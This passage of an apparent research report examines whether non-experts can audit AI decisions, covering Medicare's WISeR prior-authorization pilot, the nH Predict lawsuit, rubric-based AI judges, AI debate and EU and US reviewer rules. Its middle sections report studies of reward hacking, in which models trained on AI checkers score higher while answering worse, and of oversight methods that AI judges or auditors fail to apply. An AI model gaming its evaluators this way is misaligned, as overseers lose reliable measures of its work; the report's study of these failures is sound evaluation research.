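CMS argues that these terms discourage wrongful refusals, partly because the companies pay to handle every resubmission. The terms work much better if doctors persist. Suppose a company wrongly refuses the $1,000 treatment. If the refusal has an 80% chance of being reversed later, the company earns $48.50 on average before handling costs, which might leave it with a loss. If doctors usually give up and the chance of reversal is only 20%, the average rises to $194, and the company also has fewer resubmissions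 to handle.

CMS's audits could deter inaccurate decisions much more strongly than the quality multiplier does. CMS can withhold payments from a company that makes too many inaccurate decisions, or remove it from the programme, which would cost the company far more than a 10% cut. But the audits will deter companies only if CMS's auditors can recognise a wrongful refusal, and that may take the same domain expertise as the original decision.

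### Fewer treatments

Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University measured WISeR's early effects in an October 2026 research letter in *JAMA*. They used a database of more than 310 million patient records from hospitals and clinics across the country (HealthDay, 2026). For each state and month, they counted the visits at which traditional Medicare patients received one of the listed treatments.

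They then compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country before the programme began (2024 and 2025) and after (January to June 2026). If visits fell by 100 a month in the WISeR states and by 20 elsewhere, for example, they would attribute a fall of 80 to the programme. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affected the whole country equally.

Epidural steroid injections fell by 109.6 visits a month, or 15.0%, relative to the other states. The other listed treatments fell by 56.3 visits a month, or 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports a drop of about 20% for the listed treatments overall, but the two results together imply a drop of about 16%, because injections were much more common than the other treatments combined.

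WISeR probably caused most of this decline. The researchers found no significant change in services that didn't need approval, so patients in these states were not simply seeing doctors less often. The true effect on treatments could be slightly larger, because the study counted all of January but the programme applied only to treatments from 15 January onwards.

These figures can't show whether patients needed the missing treatments, as Neprash pointed out. The percentages imply about 730 injection visits a month before WISeR, which removed about 110 of them. Suppose that 150 of the 730 injections were unnecessary. The same 15% fall would occur if WISeR stopped 110 unnecessary injections or if it stopped injections at random, in which case about 23 would be unnecessary and 87 would be ones that patients needed.

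Some patients may also have had their injections later or in another state rather than going without. A patient whose approval took two months might have had the injection in July, just after the study period. An Oklahoma cattle farmer told CBS News that he might go to Kansas for future injections to avoid the approval process. If he did, the study would count one fewer injection in a WISeR state and one more in a comparison state, which would exaggerate the fall.

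The count also leaves out what patients received instead. A doctor in New Jersey told CBS News that one patient had gone to the hospital for more expensive care by the time approval came for a back procedure. Medicare may have saved nothing in that case.

### Late answers and broken portals

In Texas, Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to Washington Post Intelligence figures cited in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Private Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. Abe Sutton, who directs the part of CMS that runs WISeR, said he expected some difference from those plans at the start.

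Of every 100 requests in Texas, 38 failed at first and 22 of those later succeeded. Cohere's physicians may have often disagreed with the AI system, which would be encouraging, or the requesting doctors may have sent in missing documents, leaving the physicians no reason to refuse. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, or show how many of the remaining 16 patients needed the treatment.

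Other companies had more trouble. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that criticises WISeR, sued CMS for records about it and has received about 1,800 pages. Financial Express, citing these records, reports that two of the companies refused 5,944 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix Health, which handles Washington state, refused more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days.

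In Ohio, part of the risk was that a programme meant to prevent needless treatment would approve it without review. Innovaccer, the company responsible for the state, warned CMS before the launch that it hadn't had time for full testing with doctors' offices. It planned to approve requests automatically until its system was ready, and told CMS that "auto-affirming is the only path available". Doctors in Ohio also told Washington Post Intelligence that Innovaccer's portal didn't fully work for weeks, which delayed approvals.

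Some doctors in Arizona got approval but still weren't paid. Medicare requires a tracking number on each claim, and the number often arrived days after the approval. As of May, one pain doctor near Phoenix still hadn't been paid for nine epidurals, according to CBS News.

In the first three months, CMS demanded information or a corrective plan from at least four of the six companies. TechTarget says these demands concerned slow responses, technical failures and poor communication with doctors. Around the middle of the year, CMS ordered Virtix to produce a corrective plan because the company was taking too long to decide requests, according to *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes WISeR.

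An auditor can find a late decision by comparing two dates, without knowing any medicine, but finding a wrongful refusal may require a clinician who knows the condition and has time to read the file. CMS would probably have found the delays first even if wrongful refusals were doing more harm, so these demands don't show that slowness was the main problem or that most refusals were right.

CMS defends WISeR by saying that the programme applies existing coverage rules, that a clinician confirms every refusal, and that doctors can resubmit without limit. It also has good reason to look for waste. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on WISeR's listed treatments in 2024, and average spending per service had risen from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years, according to figures from the health research group KFF in Financial Express.

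Unnecessary treatment can also harm patients. In its request for applications, CMS cites a 2019 estimate that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths among Medicare patients. But Sutton acknowledged to CBS News that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse, so most patients who wait for approval have doctors whom CMS doesn't suspect of any of these.

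The programme's future is uncertain. In the summer of 2026, Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end it. According to TechTarget, CMS still plans to add more services. Planning documents that EFF obtained mention cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. A wrongful or late refusal could do far more harm for these services than for a spinal injection.

### Was missing expertise to blame?

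The best-documented errors don't seem to come from a lack of specialty knowledge. A careful layperson could have caught the error in the refusal that cited numbness the radiologist had ruled out. The software may have garbled the record, the reviewer may have signed without reading it, or both. An equally rushed spine specialist might also have signed the refusal.

Missing paperwork is another cause of refusals. Virtix Health (2026) told doctors that two of the most common gaps in requests for epidurals are missing evidence of at least four weeks of treatment, such as physiotherapy, before the injection, and missing evidence that the patient did a home exercise programme rather than just receiving instructions for one. A reviewer doesn't need to be a pain specialist to see that the evidence is missing. A specialist might be better at judging whether the patient had tried enough other treatment,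 but would still have to apply the same documentation rules.

But these examples probably understate how much specialty knowledge matters. Doctors take the most blatant mistakes to journalists, because those are easy to explain and hard to defend. If a reviewer from another specialty misjudges whether a patient's leg pain comes from a nerve root, the mistake looks like an ordinary disagreement between two doctors and might never make the news, even if it happened every day.

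Pay may encourage refusals, but it can't easily explain why the companies behaved so differently, because all six earn the same 25% rate. Virtix refused more than half of its requests, while Innovaccer planned to approve requests automatically. Differences in software, staff and the mix of requests seem more likely reasons. The shared incentive could still raise refusals at all six companies, but comparing them with each other would not show this.

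The rushed rollout probably contributed too. CMS announced WISeR in June 2025 and launched it about six months later, a pace that the chief executive of Humata Health, the company assigned to Oklahoma, called "aggressive". Critics also argue that heavy workloads make clinicians more likely to defer to the AI. The experiments on automation bias and anchoring make this plausible, but none of the WISeR figures shows how long clinicians spend on a refusal or how often they disagree with the software.

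These causes may reinforce one another. In 2025, Akinyele, Baudot and colleagues reported a field study of an AI-based tool for auditing American healthcare claims. The tool could lead to disputes over whether providers' claims were legitimate, especially when auditors relied heavily on its decisions. When the auditors' contract rewarded them for results, the tool could even limit patients' options for care. An auditor with such a contract has less reason to question an algorithm that keeps finding claims to reject.

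Akinyele and colleagues studied auditors at work, so their account is more relevant to external audit than most laboratory experiments. But it concerns how payment and reliance on AI shape an audit, and doesn't show whether auditors with more medical knowledge would have resisted those pressures. Isolating the effect of specialty in WISeR would require comparing refusals by specialists with refusals by other clinicians who had the same software, pay and time. None of the available figures include that comparison.

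### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit over an older algorithm raises similar questions about whether human reviewers exercised their own judgement. The algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long patients will need post-acute care (rehabilitation or nursing after a hospital stay). It reportedly compares each patient with similar people in a database of six million. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, one of the largest American health insurers.

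*The AIgorithm That Said No* (Dinerstein, 2026) describes a proposed class action in Minnesota brought by the estates of two patients in UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans. One patient was a 91-year-old man recovering from leg and ankle fractures, and the other was a 74-year-old who had had a stroke. The plaintiffs allege that the companies ended the patients' coverage based on the algorithm's estimates instead of their doctors' advice, and that this forced patients to leave care too early or pay thousands of dollars themselves.

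These are the plaintiffs' claims, not a court's findings. The original complaint emphasised the algorithm, while the amended one focuses on the lack of human oversight. The plaintiffs argue that the companies let nH Predict replace the individual medical judgement that Medicare's rules require, not that it was a defective product.

According to the lawsuit, appeals reversed as many as 90% of the refusals in some cases. That rate can be much higher than the error rate across all refusals, because people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose a company issues 1,000 refusals, of which 130 are wrong. If 100 patients appeal and 90 of them were wrongly refused, 90% of appeals will succeed, although only 13% of all the refusals were wrong. The other 40 wrongly refused patients did not appeal, so their refusals will stand.

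The 13% in this example comes from the US health department's inspector general, who found that 13% of the prior authorization requests refused by Medicare Advantage organisations met Medicare's coverage rules, so the organisations should have approved them. The inspector general wasn't examining nH Predict, whose error rate may be different. Dinerstein warns against treating reversal rates as error rates, but does so himself in a footnote.

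According to Dinerstein, patients and doctors appealed only a small share of Medicare Advantage's prior authorization refusals in 2024, even though about 80% of appeals succeeded at least partly. A low appeal rate therefore doesn't show that patients accept their refusals as correct. If doctors under WISeR are equally reluctant to challenge refusals, its safeguards will protect few patients, because resubmission and appeal both depend on someone objecting.

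### Cutting waste without measured harm

Some evidence also favours nH Predict. Dinerstein describes a peer-reviewed study in which the algorithm reduced coverage of post-acute care by 13%. It had little effect on whether patients initially went to a nursing facility, but stays of more than 30 days became 56% less common. The reductions were larger at for-profit facilities, which have a stronger reason to keep patients longer than necessary. The study found no increase in deaths or readmissions and concluded that the algorithm could reduce relatively low-value care.

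This result counts against the assumption that patients must have suffered because an algorithm reduced their care, but it doesn't refute the lawsuit. An algorithm could shorten thousands of stays that had gone on too long and still cut off some patients who needed more time. An average can also hide individual harm, especially if the harm is a slower recovery or a large bill rather than a death.

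Medicare has had similar results with prior authorization for ambulances. One programme required it for repeated, scheduled, non-emergency journeys, such as trips for dialysis. An evaluation that CMS published in 2021 found no adverse effect on quality or access, as measured by emergency care, hospital stays and deaths, even though Medicare had refused to approve some patients' journeys.

CMS also cites a fall in spending on five kinds of outpatient treatment, including eyelid surgery and treatment for varicose veins, after it introduced prior authorization for them. Medicare spent $51 million on these treatments in the last six months of 2019 and $35 million in the same months of 2023. This is weaker evidence because it compares two periods without a control group, and the pandemic came between them. Lower spending alone doesn't show that the remaining treatments were the right ones.

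The most relevant evidence on audits predates these AI systems. In *Monitoring for Waste* (2024), the economist Maggie Shi studied Medicare's recovery audits, in which private contractors looked for unnecessary hospital care and earned a share of the money they recovered. She estimated that Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on the audits. Most of the savings came from care that hospitals stopped providing, rather than from money they paid back, and she found no evidence that the change harmed patients' health.

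In Shi's study, the contractors had a financial reason to find waste and hospitals changed their behavior in response, yet the care that disappeared seems to have been mostly of low value. The hospitals' own doctors may have helped limit the harm, since they could decide which patients to stop admitting. The study is serious evidence against the view that paying auditors from savings inevitably hurts patients.

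WISeR could have worse effects than recovery audits. Recovery auditors review care that the patient has already received, so the hospital is the first to lose money from a wrongful decision. WISeR's refusals usually come before treatment, so the patient bears the delay. Hospitals can also treat some patients without admitting them, but a patient who can't get an injection may have no good substitute.

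Deaths, readmissions and emergency visits are also poor measures of how refusals could harm WISeR's patients. Somebody who can't drive or sleep because of back pain is unlikely to appear in any of them. CMS has suggested tracking surgery and new painkiller prescriptions after refusals, which would capture more of the harm but still miss patients who gave up on treatment and stayed at home in pain.

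## Do written criteria and AI assistants make non-experts better auditors?

Written criteria and AI assistants can supply some of the knowledge a non-expert lacks, but there is little evidence that they make audits more accurate overall, and each can pass on the error the auditor was supposed to catch. Experts can write criteria for others to apply. An AI system can advise the auditor or do the judging itself, and two AI systems can argue opposite sides before the auditor. Most of the evidence comes from AI judges, trained therapists and paid participants, not from laypeople auditing real decisions.

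### Turning expertise into a checklist

Written criteria let experts decide once how to judge an answer, and other people can then apply those criteria many times. For HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, physicians wrote separate criteria for each of 5,000 conversations about health. A criterion might require the answer to say which medicine to take and at what dose. A checker can see whether the answer includes this without knowing pharmacology.

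HealthBench's checker is an AI model, which marks each criterion as met or unmet. According to Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, the HealthBench team reported that GPT-4.1 matched human experts on all 34 criteria it evaluated. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning such marks into a score:

score = points for the criteria met / total points for all desirable criteria

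Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points.

Adding up points can hide a decisive failure. Suppose a specialist writes a checklist for refusals to cover repeat spinal injections, with five equally weighted items. The refusal should name the coverage rule, give the date of the last injection, report the pain scores correctly, explain how to resubmit, and consider function as well as pain. A refusal that met only the first four would score 80%. An auditor with a pass mark of 70% would let it stand, even if failing to consider function made the decision wrong. The specialist could make the last item compulsory, but would have to know in advance that it was decisive.

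A checker can also apply a good criterion badly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,447 cases in which an AI checker gave credit that three stronger AI models all rejected. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In others, the checker credited a claim that the answer never stated, or accepted an answer on the right topic that didn't make the required point. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar failure, "vacuous credit", in which AI judges give high scores even though the required information is missing. A hurried person could easily make the same mistakes.

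Reviewers who have a checklist may still not act on it. The Greek teachers who reviewed a proposed grade had a list of the right answers, but when the grade was too harsh, they corrected only about half of the error.

### Scoring higher and answering worse

Once a score matters, the people who build an AI system have a reason to raise it. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, warn that selecting or training a system on an AI judge's scores can favour errors the judge overlooks. Even without training, a team that tries many versions of its instructions to the system and keeps the highest-scoring one is fitting the system to the judge.

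Two experiments show that a model's score on written criteria can rise without its answers getting better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model on about 12,500 medical questions, rewarding answers that met more criteria. A panel of three leading AI models then compared its answers with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less factually correct, and much less concise.

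The criteria help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other undesirable content. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. HealthBench has a similar but smaller imbalance, at 76% to 23%.

The quality of the checker also mattered. During training, the share of newly awarded credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak checker but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one. A checker that seems acceptable when an audit begins could therefore become less reliable as developers tune the system to it.

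In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, similar training raised a small model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician criteria about whether an answer got the main decision right for that user. In one emergency, the trained model first mentioned calling 911 after 2,165 characters (roughly 350 words). When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it produced nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required it not to bury the referral in text.

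The researchers also edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the score changed. The table compares ordinary scoring with a stricter scheme that groups related criteria. A group earns points only if the answer meets all of its criteria and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care.

| Edit to the answer | Ordinary scoring | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
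| Reword it without changing the meaning | about +1 | about +1 |
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Under ordinary scoring, a developer seeking a better score could add needless tests without penalty, so a checklist like this may encourage over-provision. The stricter scheme discourages this but still deducts little when the key advice is deleted. Training with this scheme produced a score of 36.8 on the physician criteria, above 26.0 but far below the original model's 54.1.

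These results don't show that every checklist will backfire. In the second experiment, training on criteria for writing tasks improved the answers. Software generated the medical criteria used for training, so criteria written by physicians might have worked better. In both experiments, AI models judged the quality of the answers, and neither measured harm to patients.

If an external auditor scores an AI system against the same criteria every year and the operator knows them, the operator can tune the system to pass. The score could then rise while the decisions get worse. An auditor who scores the system only once isn't training it.

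### When the auditor gets a recommendation

An AI assistant might help auditors who don't know where to look by reading the file alongside them and recommending a verdict. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment of Outpatient Mental Health* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied such an assistant at Headway, an American network of mental health providers that employs some of the researchers.

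Ten auditors checked notes from patients' first appointments against 13 items, such as whether the therapist had recorded a history of trauma or asked about suicidal thoughts. From April to July 2025, they reviewed 9,711 notes without AI. In August and September, they reviewed 2,677 notes with help from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which picked out relevant passages for each item, recommended a pass or fail, and explained why.

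The average pass rate rose by about 2%, and the average review took 8.06 minutes instead of 8.77. But individual auditors' pass rates changed by anything from −35% to +35%, apparently measured item by item. Auditors passed the items on histories of trauma, self-harm and harm to others more often, and the item on having an evidence-based treatment plan less often.

Pass rates changed most on items where auditors agreed with the AI more than 90% of the time, and barely changed on other items. Either deference to the AI or good advice from it could produce this pattern. Suppose an auditor used to pass 70% of notes on trauma history and now passes 85%, nearly always agreeing with the AI. If 85% of the notes contain the history, the AI has helped the auditor find passages that were easy to miss. If only 70% do, the auditor is now passing notes that should fail because the AI passed them.

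McLeod and colleagues can't tell which happened because no independent expert assessed the notes. The study was also a before-and-after comparison, so the notes themselves may have changed. A company that judged its AI assistant by how often auditors agreed with it could mistake growing deference for better accuracy.

The auditors were licensed therapists with at least three years' practice, and they were checking other clinicians' notes, not AI decisions. A layperson would have less knowledge for judging a bad recommendation and might defer to it more. But expertise may not help much, since the expert endoscopists gave up correct diagnoses about as often as the non-experts when the AI was wrong.

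### AI judges in Rwanda

AI judges are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, who could use AI to answer clinical questions. In research there, clinicians earned $9.17 for each answer they rated. Even at a tenth of that price, checking one answer per worker every working day would cost over $13 million a year, according to *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*.

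Williams and colleagues tested whether AI judges could do this work. They used 524 question-answer pairs, with questions from Rwandan health workers and answers from AI models or local clinicians. Six other Rwandan clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria and discussed any large disagreements. Five AI judges rated the same answers on the same criteria, guided by four examples of human ratings.

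The researchers counted an AI judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was very likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude 4.1 Opus did best, meeting this standard on four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight. Claude's ratings cost about 12 cents each, one seventy-fifth of what the clinicians earned per rating.

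Even the four matches may make Claude look better than it is, because the test compares average scores. A judge could overrate the bad answers, underrate the good ones and still have the right average. On individual answers, agreement between AI judges and clinicians averaged only 0.22 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of clinicians averaged 0.32 and pairs of AI judges 0.53. An auditor who saw several AI judges agree might therefore be more confident than the evidence justified.

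All five AI judges gave virtually every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians saw some bias. Combining the judges into a jury couldn't fix this, because the average of five perfect scores is still perfect. The best jury matched the clinicians on five criteria, only one more than Claude, and the researchers had chosen its weights to fit these clinicians' scores. A jury that weighted all five judges equally matched them on one criterion.

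The clinicians are an imperfect standard too, because they tended to rate answers written by other clinicians higher. Most of the AI judges favoured longer answers more than the clinicians did. Williams and colleagues used simple instructions without Rwandan medical guidelines, and newer models with better instructions might do better.

The gap between these results and HealthBench's may come partly from the criteria, because HealthBench's checker decides whether an answer meets a specific requirement, while the Rwandan judges had to rate general qualities such as the likelihood of harm. This suggests that AI judges do better when an expert has already specified what matters in the case. But an auditor usually has only general criteria for a new file, and paying an expert to write specific ones each time would use up much of the saving.

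AI judges also have trouble noticing omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe research in which AI judges checked AI-written notes of medical visits. The judges were good at detecting added or altered facts, but when a fact was missing, they could tell the damaged note from the intact one only slightly better than chance. Telling them to check for completeness barely helped. Detection partly recovered when they compared each fact in the transcript with the note, which a layperson with enough patience could also do.

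In another evaluation that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, AI judges agreed with physicians when they used a scale to rate the safety of advice about children. But when the AI judges had to choose between pass and fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe. If unsafe answers are rare, a judge can pass nearly all of them and still agree with physicians on most answers.

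### Letting two AI systems argue

In a debate, one AI system argues that a decision was right and another argues that it was wrong. Each can answer the other's points, and a judge who knows less than either decides who won. Researchers hope that pointing out a flaw in a false argument is easier than hiding it. The judge then has to settle only the narrow point on which the two sides disagree. A simpler alternative is critique, where an AI system lists possible faults in an answer and no one defends it.

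For the refused injection, one side would cite the small fall in the pain score. The other would reply that the rule also accepts improved function, and point to the questionnaire. The auditor could then easily look up the only remaining question, whether a falling score on that questionnaire means improvement.

In early experiments, human judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, according to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which summarises work by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024). Khan and colleagues also found that stronger AI advisers got judges to agree with them more often and made the judges less accurate.

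In those experiments, however, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be right 50% of the time. Real AI systems are usually right more often than that. If a system is right 90% of the time and debate makes its auditor right 80% of the time, the audit would make decisions worse, even though debate would look very successful compared with the 50% adviser.

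A fairer comparison is with an AI adviser that argues for the answer it would give itself. Kenton and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with weaker AI models as judges. They found no consistent overall advantage for debate, though it helped when the adviser was wrong. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which any such method had beaten a leading AI model acting as this kind of adviser.

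Engels and colleagues reported in 2025 that more capable AI judges did better at evaluating debates, while more capable debaters made no difference. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions were no harder for the better judges, so those judges may simply have known more of the answers. If so, the result gives little reason to expect non-experts to judge well. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that discussing a case may lead a panel of AI judges to the same wrong conclusion.

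### Judges who already know the AI's answer

An external auditor usually knows what the AI decided before hearing any arguments. In two experiments, Recchia and colleagues tested how this affects people, using questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or medicine, and the invented language Lojban. They chose these subjects because most participants would know little about them. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

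In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then questioned an AI chatbot and could change their answers. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation, which is close to a one-round debate. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the AI alone was right on three of the four questions, or 75%.

The earlier formula for over-correction shows that participants scored lower than the AI because they rejected too many of its right answers. The AI was wrong on one question per participant, or 192 in total, and participants got 72 of those right. Their overall accuracy of 71% means they rejected about 18% of the AI's right answers. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, they could reject at most 12.5% of its right answers and still match its accuracy. The 72 successes also overstate participants' skill,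 because the chatbot had supported the right answer in 20 of those conversations.

Reading arguments for both sides made participants less likely to follow the AI and more accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group, but the planned tests showed no significant overall benefit. The improvement in cases where the AI was wrong came from an exploratory analysis, so that result needs to be replicated.

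Many successful participants caught the AI contradicting itself. A layperson can do this without knowing the subject, but it works only if the AI is inconsistent, and a more capable system could be wrong without contradicting itself.

In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them look things up. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial view, read an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

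The list of suggested questions didn't help participants, who were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively. These results give non-expert auditors little reason to rely on the system under review to tell them how to check its work.

Doing research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer, which some participants received, didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and participants may have become more confident each time they verified one. An auditor who confirms the date, the diagnosis and the pain arithmetic in a refusal could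 become overconfident in the same way.

The evidence for confirmation bias would be stronger with a large group that did the research without seeing the AI's answer. Some wrong answers may have come from misleading online information, which might have made anybody more confident in them. Ten people worked without AI and were right 73% of the time on average. Two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two did very badly, so the group is too small and varied to settle the question.

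### Using the aids on the refused injection

The invented patient's refusal is a useful test of these aids because a non-expert could understand the error once someone had pointed it out. A checklist would expose the error if its writer knew that improved function is enough and required auditors to check for it. If the checklist were based on the AI system's stated reason, the auditor would confirm the pain arithmetic and miss the error again.

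An AI assistant would help most by showing the questionnaire next to the coverage rule, because the auditor could check both. If the assistant only recommended upholding or overturning the refusal, the auditor would have little basis for deciding whether to trust it. The assistant might also repeat the audited system's error if both used the same model.

An AI judge could read every refusal the company issued, at a few cents each. It would probably be good at finding refusals that contradict the record, like the one that wrongly cited numbness. The refusal in this patient's case leaves out her improvement in function but doesn't contradict the record, and AI judges are worst at noticing omissions. Instructing the judge to compare every relevant measurement in the record with the refusal might help.

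A debate could work well here if the opposing AI found the questionnaire. It would be less useful for deciding whether her leg pain comes from an irritated nerve root, because both sides could cite findings that the auditor can't interpret. A debate could also turn the auditor against a correct refusal. AI judges in Kenton and colleagues' experiments were less accurate with debate than with a single adviser when that adviser was right, although the people in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment showed no such loss.

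## Whom do laws and standards allow to review AI decisions?

Most laws and standards allow reviewers without domain expertise. American rules on health coverage are the strictest about such expertise, but they still accept a reviewer from another specialty who has relevant training or experience. These rules mostly govern reviewers who work for the insurer, while the rules for independent auditors put more weight on knowledge of AI.

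The table compares what six sets of rules require. In the EU AI Act, overseers are people whom an organisation assigns to watch over a high-risk AI system it uses. Notified bodies are outside organisations that assess some systems before they go on sale. Medicare Advantage plans are the private alternative to traditional Medicare. SB 1120 is a California law on AI in health insurance, while AB 1405 and SB 813 are California laws on AI auditors.

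| Rule | Independence | Knowledge of AI | Power to overrule | Domain expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, overseers | Not required | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | Required | Required | Over the system, not single decisions | "Specific field", undefined |
| Medicare Advantage | Not required | Not required | Implied | Required, but not the same specialty |
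| California SB 1120 | Not required | Not required | Required | Required, but not the same specialty |
| California AB 1405 | Required | Auditors list their certifications | No | Not required |
| California SB 813 | Required | Required | No | Not required so far |

### Overseers and assessors under the EU AI Act

*Article 26* of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Under *Article 14*, the company that provides the system must enable these overseers to understand what it can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.

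Neither article mentions domain expertise. The Act's preamble points towards knowledge of AI: *Recital 91*, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, says that overseers need the necessary competence, "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy". A regulator could still reasonably argue that interpreting an AI system's output on spinal injections requires some knowledge of spines.

The EU has since weakened its separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations used to have to take measures to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, but under the AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, they only have to support the development of AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Omnibus didn't change Article 26's wording on competence, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the amended Act.

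Regulators will also have to decide how to test an overseer's competence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers a checklist for external auditors. Its sample items include whether the overseer knows that people tend to overtrust AI, whether they have been trained on the system's limitations, and whether there is a stop button. The paper warns that such a checklist, though simple to apply, might not achieve the Act's aim of reducing risk. A layperson could satisfy all three items and still be unable to tell whether the invented patient's injection was medically necessary.

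Gaube and colleagues consider it unresolved who is qualified to oversee AI. They argue that overseers can intervene only if they understand when intervention is needed and have the control to carry it out. The Act describes the control overseers need in much more detail than the understanding they need.

The Act requires two reviewers for one use of AI, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two people working independently each reject 60% of false matches, only 16% will get past both. But if each also rejects 10% of true matches, the pair will block 19% of those. The benefit will be smaller if both tend to defer to the AI system, because they will then miss many of the same errors. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities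 from this requirement on the grounds that a second check would be disproportionate.

The organisation that uses the system chooses its overseers, so they aren't external auditors. Notified bodies are closer to being external auditors. *Article 31* requires them to be independent of the system's provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Their staff can't do consultancy work that might compromise their judgement.

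Notified bodies must also have "the requisite competence in the specific field". The article doesn't say whether that field is AI assessment or the work the AI system does, such as medicine. It does require permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI, data and the Act's requirements. A body can have outsiders do some of the assessment work, provided its own staff know enough to evaluate it.

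Many of the AI systems used for the decisions that matter most to people never go through a notified body. As originally enacted, *Article 43* lets providers assess their own systems for uses such as hiring, education or access to essential services. A company that sells an AI system for grading pupils can therefore declare, without any outside check, that the system meets the Act's requirements. For AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as many medical devices, the assessor under the existing product law also checks the AI requirements. The Omnibus has amended Article 43, so some of these details may have changed.

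The Commission can extend outside assessment to more kinds of AI. It must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the work. Even then, a notified body would audit the system and wouldn't examine a particular pupil's grade.

Nobody has to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 to systems for uses such as hiring and education, but the Omnibus delayed this until 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. It is therefore too early to know how authorities will interpret "necessary competence", and several countries have not yet appointed those authorities.

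Article 26 also requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. An external auditor who arrives a year after a disputed decision might therefore find that the organisation has lawfully deleted the record of how the system reached it.

### Clinicians who refuse health coverage

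CMS tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage plans in a regulation published in the Federal Register (2023). If a plan expects to refuse a service as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional must first review the request. The reviewer must have a current licence, know Medicare's coverage rules, and have expertise in a field appropriate for the service. This applies whether an AI system or a person proposed the refusal.

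The reviewer therefore needs more than a licence, but doesn't need to share the treating doctor's specialty. CMS gave the example of a request for inpatient rehabilitation, which a rehabilitation doctor, a neurosurgeon, a physical therapist or a rehabilitation nurse could review. A generalist can qualify through relevant training or experience. If the patient appeals to the plan, the second reviewer must be a physician with appropriate expertise, but not necessarily a specialist in the same field.

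If the invented patient had a Medicare Advantage plan, a urologist would need more than a medical licence to confirm the refusal of her injection. Having also worked in a pain clinic might be enough. WISeR, however, covers traditional Medicare, and some of its documents require only an "appropriately licensed" clinician.

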